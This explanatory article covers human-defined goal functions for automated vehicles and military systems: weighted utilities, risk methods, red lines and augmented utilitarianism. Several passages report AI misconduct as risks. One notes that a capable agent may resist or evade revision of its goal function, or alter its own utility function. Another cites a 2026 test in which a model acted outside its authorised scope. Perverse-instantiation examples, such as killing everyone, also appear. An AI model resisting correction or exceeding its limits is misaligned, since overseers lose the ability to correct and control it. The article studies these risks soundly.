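# Human-defined goal functions that are updated as human preferences change

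## What a human-defined goal function is and where the idea comes from

A human-defined goal function is a mathematical function, written by people, that gives a value to each possible result of a machine's actions. The machine may not alter the function, but it chooses how to score well on it. People rewrite the function when their preferences change. Researchers at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research, and at Utrecht University have developed the idea since 2018, with automated vehicles and military systems as their main cases. The idea is part of the wider study of value alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that adhere to human ethical values.

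In *Governing Ethical and Effective Behaviour of Intelligent Systems* (2019), an article on military uses of the idea, Elands, Huizing and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car that has to bring a passenger from A to B. Its goal function combines travel time, passenger comfort, environmental impact and road safety, and the car itself chooses the route and driving style that best serve this combination. The function has to reflect both the passenger's interest in comfort and arrival time and society's interest in safety and the environment. With the same function, the car can choose the motorway on a quiet morning and a side road in heavy traffic.

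### The basic terms

An *agent* is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. Here it is the car's control system. A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, such as the car being in the left lane at 80 kilometres an hour with a lorry ahead. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, such as braking. A *policy* is a plan that pairs every state with an action, and "brake whenever the gap ahead falls below two seconds" would be part of one.

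*Utility* is the number that the goal function gives to a result, which is why many writers call a goal function a utility function. A safe arrival after half an hour might have a utility of 8, and the same arrival after an hour a utility of 6. A *weight* fixes how much one good counts against the others. In the simplest form of goal function, people score each good, multiply each score by its weight and add up:

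U = (w₁ × time) + (w₂ × comfort) + (w₃ × environment) + (w₄ × safety)

Suppose the weights are 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, with time first and safety last, and every good is scored from 0 to 10, with higher scores better. A motorway that scores 9, 7, 4 and 7 has a weighted total of 6.8. A slower ring road that scores 5, 6, 7 and 8 has a total of 7.0, so the car takes the ring road. If 0.1 of the weight moves from safety to time, the motorway rises to 7.0 and the ring road falls to 6.7. The car then takes the motorway, although its navigation software hasn't changed.

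Results are seldom certain, so the agent needs a way to value actions with uncertain results. *Expected utility* is the average of the possible utilities, each counted in proportion to its probability. If the ring road has a one-in-ten chance of roadworks that would cut its utility to 4.0, its expected utility under the original weights is 0.9 × 7.0 + 0.1 × 4.0 = 6.7. The motorway, with a certain utility of 6.8, then becomes the better choice. In general, the expected utility of taking action a in state s is the sum, over every state s′ that might follow, of the probability of s′ multiplied by U(s′).

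A *reward function* serves a similar purpose in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The function scores the program at each step. For example, a delivery robot might gain one point for each parcel it delivers and lose five for each collision, and training steers it towards the behaviour that earns the most points over time.

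A goal function describes a quantity of which more is always better, unlike a goal in the ordinary sense, which a person either reaches or fails to reach, such as being at the station by nine. In her 2020 commentary on the article *Fully Autonomous AI*, the computer scientist Louise Dennis pointed to the conceptual gap in reducing the whole task of creating a complex system to defining such a quantity. She also argued that an AI that cannot change its utility function may still be fully autonomous. The Dutch researchers, Elands and his co-authors, see their machines in a similar way, but they avoid the word "autonomous" because readers take it to mean that a system picks its own ethical goals.

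### The 2018 proposal

Utility functions were a standard tool of economics and AI long before anyone at TNO used them. In *Telling autonomous systems what to do*, Werkhoven, Kester and Neerincx (2018) added an argument about the division of labour between people and machines. They started from the problem that autonomous machines could not yet handle failures and unexpected situations, and engineers could not write a procedure for each one because the state-action space would become unmanageably large.

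The state-action space is the set of all pairs of a situation and something the machine could do in it. It grows quickly as the description of the situation gets more detailed. Just twenty yes-or-no facts about a traffic scene, such as whether the road is wet or whether there is a cyclist on the right, give 1,048,576 possible states. With five possible actions in each state, a complete book of procedures needs more than five million entries. With ten more facts, it needs more than five billion.

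Werkhoven and colleagues argued that machines should become "self-aware", by which they meant only that machines should be able to assess and manage their own condition so that they can cope with unexpected events. They wanted people to stop writing procedures and instead supply goal functions that specify the utility of every possible outcome. They added that machines would need to understand human behaviour well enough to explain how they performed a task and to agree with people on joint goals.

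There are at least as many outcomes to value as there are situations to foresee, but a goal function doesn't have to list them. The weighted sum above covers every trip the car could make, including trips nobody imagined, with four numbers and a method of scoring each good. People therefore don't have to foresee every situation, but they still have to think of everything that matters in one, because whatever the function leaves out counts for nothing. If noise is not part of the environmental score, for example, the car will treat a route that wakes a whole street at night exactly like one that does not.

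The proposal still uses rules. Werkhoven and his co-authors listed them, along with norms, constraints and moral values, among the things a goal function should include. For example, a speed limit can be included as a heavy penalty for speeding or as a strict limit on what the car may do.

### Separating the goal from the ability to reach it

People can let a machine choose how to pursue a goal only if engineers can set that goal separately from the machine's problem-solving ability. Aliman, Kester and colleagues, in *Orthogonality-based disentanglement of responsibilities for ethical intelligent systems* (2019), made this separation central to the scheme and used the term "human-defined goal functions". They placed the system's problem-solving ability on one axis and its ethical abilities, which are based on human values expressed as numbers, on another. The axes are orthogonal, so a designer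 can change one without changing the other. The separation also makes society responsible for the values and the manufacturer responsible for a machine that pursues them competently.

The vocabulary recalls a better-known claim, the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) named and defended in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a system of almost any ability could in principle pursue almost any goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A system could excel at all of these and use them only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom allowed some exceptions, since a very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also argued that the thesis could hold even if there are objective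 moral facts, because a system might plan brilliantly but lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them.

Armstrong (2013), in *General purpose intelligence*, argued for a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis: if humans can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals. Some philosophers doubt that intelligence and goals are so independent. Learning to respond to what is ethically relevant may be tied to learning to respond to evidence in general, in which case it might be hard to build a very capable system without some moral sensitivity.

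The goal-function proposal does not depend on the outcome of that argument. In *Moral programming*, Aliman and Kester (2022) assume only that at least one AI architecture lets designers freely combine goals and problem-solving ability, and they believe such architectures already exist. They warn readers not to confuse this assumption with Bostrom's thesis, which is about all possible agents. Their examples include deep-learning systems and planners that use Markov decision processes, a standard model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. The planners fit the assumption well, since their utility function is a separate input that an engineer can swap. Deep learning is a weaker example, because training can shape a network's skills and aims together, in which case no one can replace the aims separately.

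Bostrom's thesis also matters to the proposal because, if he is right, people can't count on an intelligent machine to arrive at decent goals on its own and have to supply them. *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) illustrates the danger with a household robot that correctly infers the nutritional value of the family pet but doesn't understand what the animal means to the family. The robot's goal is incomplete rather than hostile, and the more capable the machine, the more damage a small omission can do. The thesis doesn't guarantee that people will be able to supply the right goals, however. Bostrom noted that a combination of goal and intelligence can be logically possible but still hard to build, even for someone who already knows how to build the intelligence.

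The separation also has a simpler engineering justification. Elands and colleagues observed that in conventional systems, the objectives are often implicit in the problem-solving code. The manufacturer's programmers have then in effect chosen the objectives, which are difficult to change after delivery. A separate goal function lets lawmakers make that choice and others inspect it.

### Rules, explicit functions and learned rewards

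A goal function is one of several ways to direct a machine, and they differ most in what they ask of people.

To govern a system with rules, someone has to anticipate the situations it will face, write down what it should do in each, and decide what happens when two rules conflict, as when a car can keep a safe distance from a cyclist only by crossing a solid line. Elands and his co-authors grant that rules are transparent and that it is generally clear when a system has broken one. But they object that no one can write a rule for every situation, and that conflicts between rules require a trade-off anyway. A designer who starts to rank rules by how much is at stake is already beginning to define a goal function.

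To write an explicit goal function, people have to state their trade-offs as numbers, which many will find uncomfortable. Most drivers accept some risk to save time, but few would want to write down how much. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* argues for stating utilities openly anyway, because people can then debate them and an analyst can vary them to see whether a disputed number would change the decision, as it would in the route example above. The same textbook acknowledges that such public decisions are often controversial because people have no common utility function, and that designing one is particularly difficult when it has to include things nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status.

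A system can learn a reward function from people's examples or judgements, so nobody has to put a value into words. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes what people do and infers a reward function that would explain their behaviour. In reward modelling, people evaluate samples of a system's behaviour and a second model learns to predict their judgements. *Tell Me What You Want (What You Really, Really Want)* (2024) recommends learning from demonstration for behaviour that is hard to codify but can be shown by example. It also draws attention to the expectations that people share without stating them, which mostly concern how someone ought to carry out a task. Even fetching a tool for a colleague involves many of these expectations. The author of an explicit function has to remember each one, while a learning system might pick them up from examples.

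Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, argued for writing the function by hand because human moral intuitions are complex and ambiguous, and designers could use existing findings about them from neuroscience and psychology instead of having a machine learn them from scratch. They cited a theorem from cybernetics, the study of control and communication, which states that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A function that respects people's moral intuitions must therefore model those intuitions. This seems right, but a learned reward function also models human intuitions, so the theorem does not favour either method. The better argument for the explicit function is political. Citizens can read it and object to a particular weight, and a legislature can change that weight, which is much harder to do with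 a preference in a trained network.

In practice the methods overlap. Liza Tennant, who studies moral reasoning in learning agents, describes in her Future of Life Institute profile a spectrum from rules imposed from above to values inferred entirely from feedback, and finds too little work in the middle. She wants to combine learning with explicit, quantitative definitions of moral objectives. The Dutch project has also moved towards that middle. *Modelling Societal Preferences for Automated Vehicle Behaviour with Ethical Goal Functions* (2025), by Gros, Kester and colleagues, presents the first measured function of its kind for automated vehicles. The researchers chose the goods it includes and derived their weights from survey participants' choices.

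The proposal assumes that the numbers will be wrong at first and go out of date later, however people arrive at them, so it places the function in a cycle. People write the function, the machine acts on it by whatever means score best, and people compare the effects with what they had hoped for. They then revise the function by shifting a weight or adding a good they had forgotten, and the machine carries on under the new version. Aliman and Kester call this a socio-technological feedback loop and liken the updates to regular votes in a democracy. The cycle works only if people notice the effects in time. In their 2022 chapter they repeat a 1960 warning from Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, who imagined an automated bottle factory set to maximise production. Its owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped the machines six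 months earlier.

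## How an agent chooses its own means under a goal function

Once people have written a goal function, the machine decides for itself how to act on it. Elands and colleagues worked out this stage in detail for military missions. Their framework requires a system to make the decisions that qualified people would make in the same situation if they had enough time and information.

They were dissatisfied with the way armed forces already make such decisions. Rules of engagement, which set out when soldiers may use force, often need further interpretation in the field, where time is short and people can feel uncertain about ethical choices. Commanders seldom quantify the link between actions and mission goals, so they tend to measure effort, such as the number of sorties or munitions dropped, instead of results. Responsibility is also hard to assign because many people and some software contribute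 to a single operation. For example, programs already help estimate collateral damage, and their designers decided which information to treat as noise.

### Who sets the goals

In the framework, the legislature writes the ethical goal function. It covers a society's ethical and legal values, including the laws of war, and should ideally apply to any type of military operation. When the government approves a mission, it sets the strategic goals together with the military authorities and adds rules of engagement as constraints. The commander uses these to write a mission goal function, which must comply with the ethical one. The mission goal function gives a value to every possible transition, meaning a starting state, an action and the state that follows.

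If no ethical goal function is available and time is short, the commander may define the ethical and legal aspects himself and leave the legislature to evaluate his choices. This exception is large because it covers every urgent mission until a legislature writes an ethical goal function.

The manufacturer has no say in the goals, but it must build a system that pursues them properly and test it before deployment against the ethical goal function and a variety of missions. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) argue independently against letting engineers set the weights in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Their example is a controller for a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant. An engineer would usually penalise floods heavily, reward power output and penalise any failure to meet irrigation demand, then run the system and adjust the numbers until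 the behaviour looks acceptable. The engineer is then guessing both what the government wants and how the controller will respond to each change, and Hayes and colleagues object to leaving important decisions to such guesses.

The system must never change its own goal function, because it would then be setting ethical policy, which the framework reserves for people. Elands and colleagues suggest that secure technology such as blockchain might also stop malicious people from tampering with the function. A separate problem is that a capable agent may have its own reasons to resist or evade a revision. Louise Dennis, in her commentary on *Fully Autonomous AI*, thinks it highly likely that people will build AIs that can change their utility functions. Designers therefore have to enforce the rule, since they can't assume that machines will be unable to break it.

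### From observation to action

The system first estimates the current state of the world, including its own condition. It then predicts how each available course of action would change that state, scores each predicted result with the mission goal function and selects the course with the best score. Before it acts, it explains its choice to the commander, who can approve or veto it. The commander can also ask in advance what the goal function would lead to in hypothetical scenarios. During the mission, the system reports its performance, and the commander or an operator can abort the mission if the system performs far below expectations or departs from the mission goal function, perhaps because a component has failed.

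Suppose an automated lorry has to take medical supplies to a field hospital. It checks its fuel and the latest road reports, finds two usable routes and predicts each route's scores for time, environment and safety on a scale from 0 to 1. When the hospital is about to run out of supplies, the commander gives these three scores weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. For a routine delivery, the weights are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4.

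| Route | Time | Environment | Safety | Urgent total | Routine total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The urgent total for route A is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.72, and the lorry takes that route. On a routine run it takes route B. The planner is the part of the software that finds routes, predicts their effects and picks the one with the highest total, and it is the same in both cases. The commander can also work out how much the precise weights matter. If environment and safety share the remaining weight equally, route A scores higher whenever time's weight is above about 0.47, so two officers who disagree over whether time's weight should be 0.6 or 0.7 would still send the lorry the same way.

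Because the system scores each good separately, it can explain its choice in terms a person can check. Under the urgent weights, route A gains 0.24 over route B on time and loses 0.10 on environment and 0.04 on safety. Hayes and colleagues show why this is useful with the example of a robot that has smashed a vase. A robot that has learned only a single overall score can report that swerving would have lowered the score by 3.451, but its owner learns almost nothing from that. If it keeps its objectives separate, it can report that swerving would have saved the vase but made a collision with the family dog 0.5 per cent more likely. The owner may reply that the robot overestimated the risk to the dog, in which case the prediction needs correcting, or that such a small risk was worth taking, in which case the goal function needs correcting.

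### Choosing under risk

The lorry's predictions are rarely certain. Suppose a shorter route crosses a bridge that is 90 per cent likely to be intact. The trip has a utility of 1 if the bridge is intact and 0 if it is down, because the supplies never arrive. A detour guarantees a utility of 0.7. The expected utility of the bridge is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so a system that maximises expected utility takes the bridge. A system that optimises the worst case compares 0 with 0.7 and takes the detour.

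Elands and colleagues mention both methods without recommending either, but someone has to choose because the method, like the weights, affects what the lorry does. A lorry that maximises expected utility takes the bridge whenever the probability of success is above 70 per cent, while one that judges by the worst case avoids it even at 99.9 per cent. Over a hundred such trips, taking the bridge would bring a total utility of about 90 instead of 70, but the hospital would get nothing on about ten of them. Whether that trade-off is acceptable is an ethical question, so the choice of method seems to belong with the legislature or the commander, not the manufacturer.

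The worst-case method also requires someone to decide which outcomes are too unlikely to count. A fatal crash is possible on any road, so if the system counts every possible outcome, all routes have the same worst case and it can't rank them.

Most plans have several uncertain steps, and the system has to combine their risks. If the lorry had to cross three such bridges, each with a 90 per cent chance of success, the whole plan would succeed only about 73 per cent of the time. Its expected utility would fall from 0.9 to about 0.73, barely above that of the detour.

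People must also decide over what period they want to balance the things they value. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a daily journey, where a traveller might want a good balance of time, cost and comfort either on average or on every trip. A lorry that alternates between a fast, dirty route and a slow, clean one may balance speed and cleanliness well on average, but not on any one trip.

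### Updating a planner and updating a learned policy

Elands and colleagues claim several advantages for the framework but acknowledge that research still has to validate them. One claimed advantage is that people can easily update a system's goals after deployment. This is true of the lorry above because it reads the goal function again before every trip.

Planning in full at every step takes a great deal of computation, so many learning systems instead learn a policy in training that leads directly from a situation to an action, as the blog post *Orthogonality is expensive* explains. The policy depends on the reward function used in training and may be very bad for a different one. The system may even lack the knowledge that a new goal requires, since it learned only what affected its old reward. If a lorry trained purely for speed never learned what makes a route polluting, changing a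 weight in its goal function would not be enough to make it drive cleanly. The post concludes that fully separating goals from problem-solving trades off against efficiency, so people shouldn't expect it by default. A reader's comment on the post adds that foundation models, large models trained on broad data, can pursue any goal that is plausible given their training, which is a more limited kind of flexibility.

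A possible remedy is to prepare a system for many sets of weights in advance. Hayes and colleagues argue that an agent trained on several objectives can switch policies when people change their minds, without being taken out of operation. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025), however, argues that existing methods assume fixed objectives and break down when the weights shift during operation.

An experiment in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) suggests that giving an objective more weight raises an agent's score on it more reliably for some objectives than for others. The researchers trained agents to play three video games under any weighting of three objectives. For each game, they gave a selected agent thirty different sets of weights and measured the rank correlation between each objective's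 weight and the agent's score on it. This correlation is 1 if the score always rises with the weight, 0 if the two are unrelated and −1 if the score always falls.

In Tetris the correlations were 0.87, 0.73 and 0.70, and the agent adapted when the researchers changed the weights mid-game. In a team battle game, the correlations for two objectives were 0.74 and 0.52, but the weight on the third, which concerned towers, made almost no difference (0.06). In Snake, one objective had a correlation of −0.66, so giving it more weight tended to lower its score, perhaps because of a flaw in the reward design. The usual performance measures did not reliably reveal these failures. In the team battle game, for instance, an agent that ignored the weights was ahead on three of the four measures.

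The researchers used games and tested only one method of training steerable agents, so the figures don't apply to vehicles. But the results show that a learned system can be given a new weight and not change its behavior, or change it in the wrong direction. A legislature that raises the weight on safety would need evidence from tests that the machines had become safer.

Designers can also build some of the separation back into a learning system. *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (Shabadi and Mallik, 2026) describes a system in which each objective has its own policy, and the policies bid to choose the next action, with higher bids in more urgent situations. When people add or drop an objective, they add or remove its policy. The method relies on objectives of the same kind, such as a set of places to reach, so it may not suit goods as different as comfort and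 road safety.

Even when the software is easy to update, earlier decisions may be costly to undo. Hayes and colleagues give the example of military purchasing, where a truck may take a week to build and a submarine more than ten years. A government can switch to a new plan when its priorities change, but it may have to pay for abandoned production and retraining, and its forces may be unbalanced in the meantime.

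### Public scrutiny and clear responsibility

Another claimed advantage is that courts, allies and non-governmental organisations can inspect a published ethical goal function. But they can't predict how the system will behave from the weights alone. Hayes and colleagues note that doubling the weight on power may not double a power plant's output, because the relationship between weights and results may not be linear. They recommend showing decision-makers the range of policies that could be best under some set of preferences, with the results of each. For an ethical goal function, this would mean publishing what the system does under the chosen weights and under the main alternatives. The mission goal function is harder to scrutinise, since a commander can hardly publish it before the mission.

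The framework is also supposed to make clear who is responsible when something goes wrong. The courts examine evidence and explanations from the commander, the manufacturer and the system itself, then decide who is accountable. The legislature would be responsible for a weakness in the values, the commander for a badly defined mission, and the manufacturer for a machine that failed to follow its goal function.

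Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, provide a way to test this claim, building on two conditions for human control of AI from earlier philosophical work. *Tracking* requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, as the mercury in a thermometer responds to temperature. *Tracing* requires at least one person who designs or interacts with the system to have a proper moral and technical understanding of it. They add that people's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system.

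An explicit goal function should help with tracking if it captures the relevant reasons and the system responds to the function's weights. The rank correlations in the game experiment measured the second condition. Tracing is harder for the framework, because legislators may understand the values without understanding the machine, and the engineers who understand the machine have no authority over the values. The commander would have to understand both well enough to judge a proposed plan, probably with help from the system's explanations.

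It is also doubtful whether the commander's responsibility matches his control. The framework allows him to veto a plan. But anyone who intervenes against plans or actions the machine derived from its goal functions is accountable for disregarding the limits set by the legislature or the military authorities, and may have to justify the decision to the judicial authorities. This discourages reckless interference, but it could also make approval the safer choice for a commander who has doubts and only a few seconds to act on them. Elands and colleagues argue that people under time pressure are prone to error and bias, and this also applies to a commander reviewing a plan.

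### Harmful means and red lines

A machine that may choose its own means may choose harmful ones. Suppose the lorry finds a route C that runs at speed through a crowded market, with scores of 1.0 for time, 0.5 for environment and 0.2 for safety. Under the urgent weights its total is 0.74, which beats route A. The goal function includes the right goods, but a large enough gain in time outweighs the danger. The result could have been worse if the function had left out safety. When a machine satisfies the letter of a goal in a way that the people who set it would abhor, the failure is called *perverse instantiation*. The commander could raise the weight on safety until route C loses, but that would affect every other trip.

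Elands and colleagues suggest combining the goal function with some hard-coded rules, such as the rules of engagement, which act as red lines. If the lorry may never take a route with a safety score below 0.5, it discards route C before comparing totals and takes route A, which has a total of 0.72. A stricter minimum of 0.7 also rules out route A and leaves route B, at 0.62. Utility is then 0.12 lower than it would be with no red line. Elands and colleagues accept that hard rules may in theory lead to worse results, but they expect people to trust a system with such rules more and to understand its behaviour more quickly. The calculated loss may also be wrong. If the goal function overvalues route C because the people who defined it forgot something, the rule prevents a mistake.

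Red lines can also express preferences that a weighted sum cannot. De las Heras Molins and colleagues point out that weighted sums can't enforce a strict priority of one objective over another and can never select certain compromises. Suppose three options score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two goods. If the weights sum to 1, the larger weight is at least 0.5, so one of the extreme options always totals at least 0.5 and beats the compromise, which totals 0.4. A rule that each good must score at least 0.3 leaves only the compromise. Hayes and colleagues add that many people may find it morally unacceptable to combine ethical matters and economic results in one score.

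Rules can conflict, however, or every available option may break one of them, and someone then has to decide beforehand whether the lorry should wait, call for help or take the least bad route. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recommend setting limits earlier, by defining the morally loaded situations in which a system ought to operate. They compare this with how carmakers specify the roads and weather an automated vehicle can handle. For the lorry, designers might exclude crowded streets from the start, so that it never has to weigh pedestrians' safety there against the hospital's needs.

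A red line also has to hold when crossing it would help with the task. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that a highly capable model sometimes acted outside its authorised scope even after reasoning that it was doing so, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. These were simulations without the developer's standard safeguards. The same year, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model that had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set, Digital Trends reported in *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

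A planner that removes forbidden options before scoring the rest is a firmer safeguard than an instruction a model must interpret, but it can still miss a forbidden option. If the lorry's system misclassifies the market as an empty square, route C may pass the safety rule.

### The dispute over weapons

Elands and colleagues designed their framework partly for weapons, and some critics would object to autonomous weapons even if the machines chose well. Heller (2023) divides the criticisms of these weapons into two groups. Some critics expect bad consequences because, they argue, machines lack human understanding and compassion and so will never be able to comply with international humanitarian law. Others hold that it is wrong in itself for a machine to decide to kill, for instance because a combatant who uses lethal force must suffer psychologically and risk sacrifice, which no machine can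 do.

Heller rejects both kinds of criticism because they assume an idealised soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. If real soldiers fall short of that ideal, a machine can improve on them without meeting it. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a reply to Heller, finds his case unpersuasive. It argues that war fought by humans together with autonomous weapons is likely to be less humane, and questions whether legal abstraction is a fruitful approach to the matter.

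In *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, a submission to the UK Parliament, Enemark traces the dispute over autonomous weapons to different ideas of what it means to be ethical. Supporters usually expect the weapons to achieve better outcomes than humans would, while opponents usually insist that only human moral agency can restrain weapons sufficiently. If the goal-function framework worked, it could answer critics who worry about outcomes, because people could test whether a system complied with the laws of war. It would not satisfy critics who believe a human has to make the decision, whatever weights were chosen.

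The two sides also differ over the moral pressure on commanders. Elands and colleagues think excessive pressure can lead to over-cautious decisions, and they count relieving it as an advantage of their framework. A critic who believes that human moral agency restrains the use of weapons may see that pressure as part of the restraint. The framework still lets a person approve or veto a plan. Wood, a researcher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that even this is not always necessary, and that armed forces can permissibly use some systems that select and attack targets without human input or oversight at the time.

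## What a goal function must take into account

The lorry that speeds through a crowded market is a mild case of perverse instantiation. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (Aliman and Kester, 2019) lists worse ones. Bostrom imagined an AI that has to make people smile and paralyses their facial muscles, and another that has to make people happy and implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy imagined an AI that has to make all people happy and either lobotomises everyone or kills everyone, so that no unhappy people remain.

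Aliman and Kester trace these failures to two mistakes. One is a badly specified goal. Happiness is only part of what psychologists mean by well-being, which one common measure divides into positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement. Electrodes might produce positive emotions but hardly the other four. A goal that included all five would probably rule out the frozen smiles, the electrodes and the lobotomies.

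The goal of making all people flourish, in this fuller sense, would not rule out the killing, because a world with no people has nobody who fails to flourish. Killing can also raise average well-being. If nine people have a well-being of 8 and a tenth has 2, the average is 7.4, and killing the tenth person raises it to 8. Using the total instead would count against that killing, since the total would fall from 74 to 72. But the machine could then kill all ten people and replace them with a hundred at 1, for a total of 100. Aliman and Kester add the case of a secret genocide that continues until the few people left in later generations all flourish. The survivors don't know about the genocide, so they feel no distress over it that could count against it.

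The other mistake is what Aliman and Kester call the *perspectival fallacy of utility assignment*. The people who write the function score the final outcome as if they were remote observers, and leave out their own current reactions to how it comes about. When they then call the result perverse, they are judging it from the perspective they left out. Aliman and Kester instead propose *augmented utilitarianism*, in which people value whole transitions as they themselves experience them.

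### From outcomes to experienced transitions

The simplest goal function is U(s′), which assigns a value only to the resulting state. Classical utilitarianism has this form because it judges an action by the welfare it leads to.

Aliman and Kester show what is missing with an example from population ethics, the branch of philosophy that deals with choices affecting how many people will live. Most people would prefer a future with 10 billion excellent lives to one with 10,000 billion lives barely worth living. A utilitarian who adds up welfare has to prefer the larger population whenever its lives are more than a thousandth as good as those in the smaller one, which Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. Now suppose that the 10,000 billion people already exist. Nearly all of them would have to die out or be killed to reach the smaller population, so choosing it seems repugnant in this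 case. U(s′) gives the smaller population the same value in both cases because it depends only on the final state.

The next version, U(s, a, s′), includes the starting state and the action. Designers could instead include the history in s′, so that "10 billion people after a genocide" and "10 billion people" are different states. This works mathematically, but Aliman and Kester aren't trying to restate other ethical theories in terms of outcomes, and designers are less likely to forget the starting state and action if they are separate inputs. Engineers use both kinds of reward function in reinforcement learning, but Aliman and Kester argue that U(s′) is a safety risk for ethical functions in critical fields.

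People also judge the same transition differently. In the Moral Machine experiment, people around the world responded to dilemmas for self-driving cars, and their answers differed greatly between cultures. Aliman and Kester therefore add a perceiver x, the person who makes the judgement. The full version also includes the time t, because that person's judgement can change.

| Function | What it can tell apart |
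|---|---|
| U(s′) | Different final states |
| U(s, a, s′) | The same final state reached by consent or by force |
| Uₓ(s, a, s′) | Your judgement of a transition and your neighbour's |
| Uₓ((s, a, s′), t) | Your judgement today and your judgement in ten years |

In *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, Aliman and Kester express the dependence on the perceiver as an equation:

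Uₓ(s, a, s′) = vₓ(mₓ((s, a, s′), Bₓ, Pₓ, Eₓ))

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. Suppose x is considering whether an automated ambulance should race through her street at night to reach a patient. In the transition (s, a, s′), s is the patient waiting, a is the fast drive, and s′ is the patient in hospital. Bₓ stands for signals from inside x's body, which she notices as a general feeling that varies in pleasantness and agitation. Pₓ is her prior experience, which may include an ambulance reaching a relative too late. Eₓ is what she perceives around her, such as children playing outside her window. The function mₓ combines all this into a mental state, her reaction to the imagined drive, and vₓ turns that reaction into a number. A neighbour once injured by a speeding car could imagine the same drive and arrive at a much lower number.

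B, P and E come from a school of neuroscience which holds that the brain constructs every mental state from bodily sensations, sensations from the world and past experience. On this view, every moral judgement involves feeling, even if it seems unemotional to the person making it. A function with no inputs for feeling would therefore omit part of every judgement it is supposed to model.

Nobody could calculate a utility from the equation as it stands. Aliman and Kester call it naive and simplified, and they describe vₓ only as a scientifically determined transformation that x chooses. At this stage the equation is a list of what a utility depends on. It also makes people's numbers harder to combine, because if each person chooses her own v, a 7 from one may not mean the same as a 7 from another.

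### Requisite variety and dyadic morality

Aliman and Kester have two arguments for so many inputs, one from cybernetics and one from psychology.

The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby's *law of requisite variety* holds that a system can cope with a variety of disturbances only if it has a sufficient variety of responses. A heating system that can only switch on and off can't keep a house comfortable in a heatwave. Aliman and Kester apply the law by treating value alignment as a security problem. They imagine an attacker who knows people's moral intuitions and looks for cases that the function misjudges. If the function takes only the injury as input, it gives a surgeon's incision and a mugger's knife wound of the same depth the same score. Suppose people would rate the operation 9 and the mugging 1. The shared score will be wrong by at least 4 for one of them, however the function's weights are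 adjusted. The designer has to add an input that separates the two cases, such as the agent's intention or the patient's consent.

The law sets a minimum but doesn't specify which inputs matter, and each new input must be measured and gives the attacker another possible target. In their 2022 chapter, Aliman and Kester look for the smallest set of elements that could represent most ethical frameworks. They provisionally choose four: the perceiver, the agent, the action and the *patient*, meaning whoever the action is done to.

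These elements closely match the theory of *dyadic morality*, developed by the psychologists Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray. According to the theory, people judge acts against a template in which an intentional agent damages a vulnerable patient. The more clearly they perceive that pattern, the more immoral the act seems. Condemnation also involves a broken norm and a negative feeling. Culture affects whom people regard as vulnerable and what they regard as damage, so people who share the template can still disagree about particular acts.

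Aliman and Kester report a study in which the time people took to call an act immoral predicted the time they took to call it harmful. This suggests that the two judgements are closely linked, but it doesn't show which comes first, since people might condemn an act and only then look for a victim. The 2022 chapter also cites a rival theory in which moral judgement is not limited to harm. The case for the four elements doesn't depend on which theory is right, because it requires only the weaker claim that people attend to more than outcomes. For example, the chapter reports that people considered crashes with self-driving cars more severe than similar crashes with human drivers, whatever the cause.

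If utility depends on mental states, a goal function will go out of date even if nobody revises a principle, because people's memories, surroundings and feelings change. Schein and Gray also describe a loop in which people discuss an act, come to see more harm in it, condemn it more strongly and discuss it again. In theory the time t in the function allows for these changes, but no one can write down today how people will react in ten years. Aliman and Kester therefore leave t out, treat people's reactions as fixed while they assign utilities, and have society revise the function at regular intervals. They assume the revisions will be frequent enough to keep up with changes in moral opinion.

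### Prejudiced reactions and unforeseen plans

A function that models people's reactions also models the flaws in those reactions. If most residents of a city distrust a minority, their unease and stereotypes affect the mental states that the function measures, so a delivery robot could score well by avoiding the minority's district. People's judgements are also subject to influences that they would themselves dismiss. For example, people can judge a moral event with more detachment when they read about it in a second language, and an accurate model of human judgement would reproduce that effect.

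Aliman and Kester answer that augmented utilitarianism is not a normative theory, so it does not prescribe what people ought to do. They offer it as a way to find out what a society should want an agent to do *if* it wants to maximise expected utility, and they leave the society to decide what counts as utility. The 2022 chapter describes the framework as an empty scaffold that people can fill with the ethical theory of their choice.

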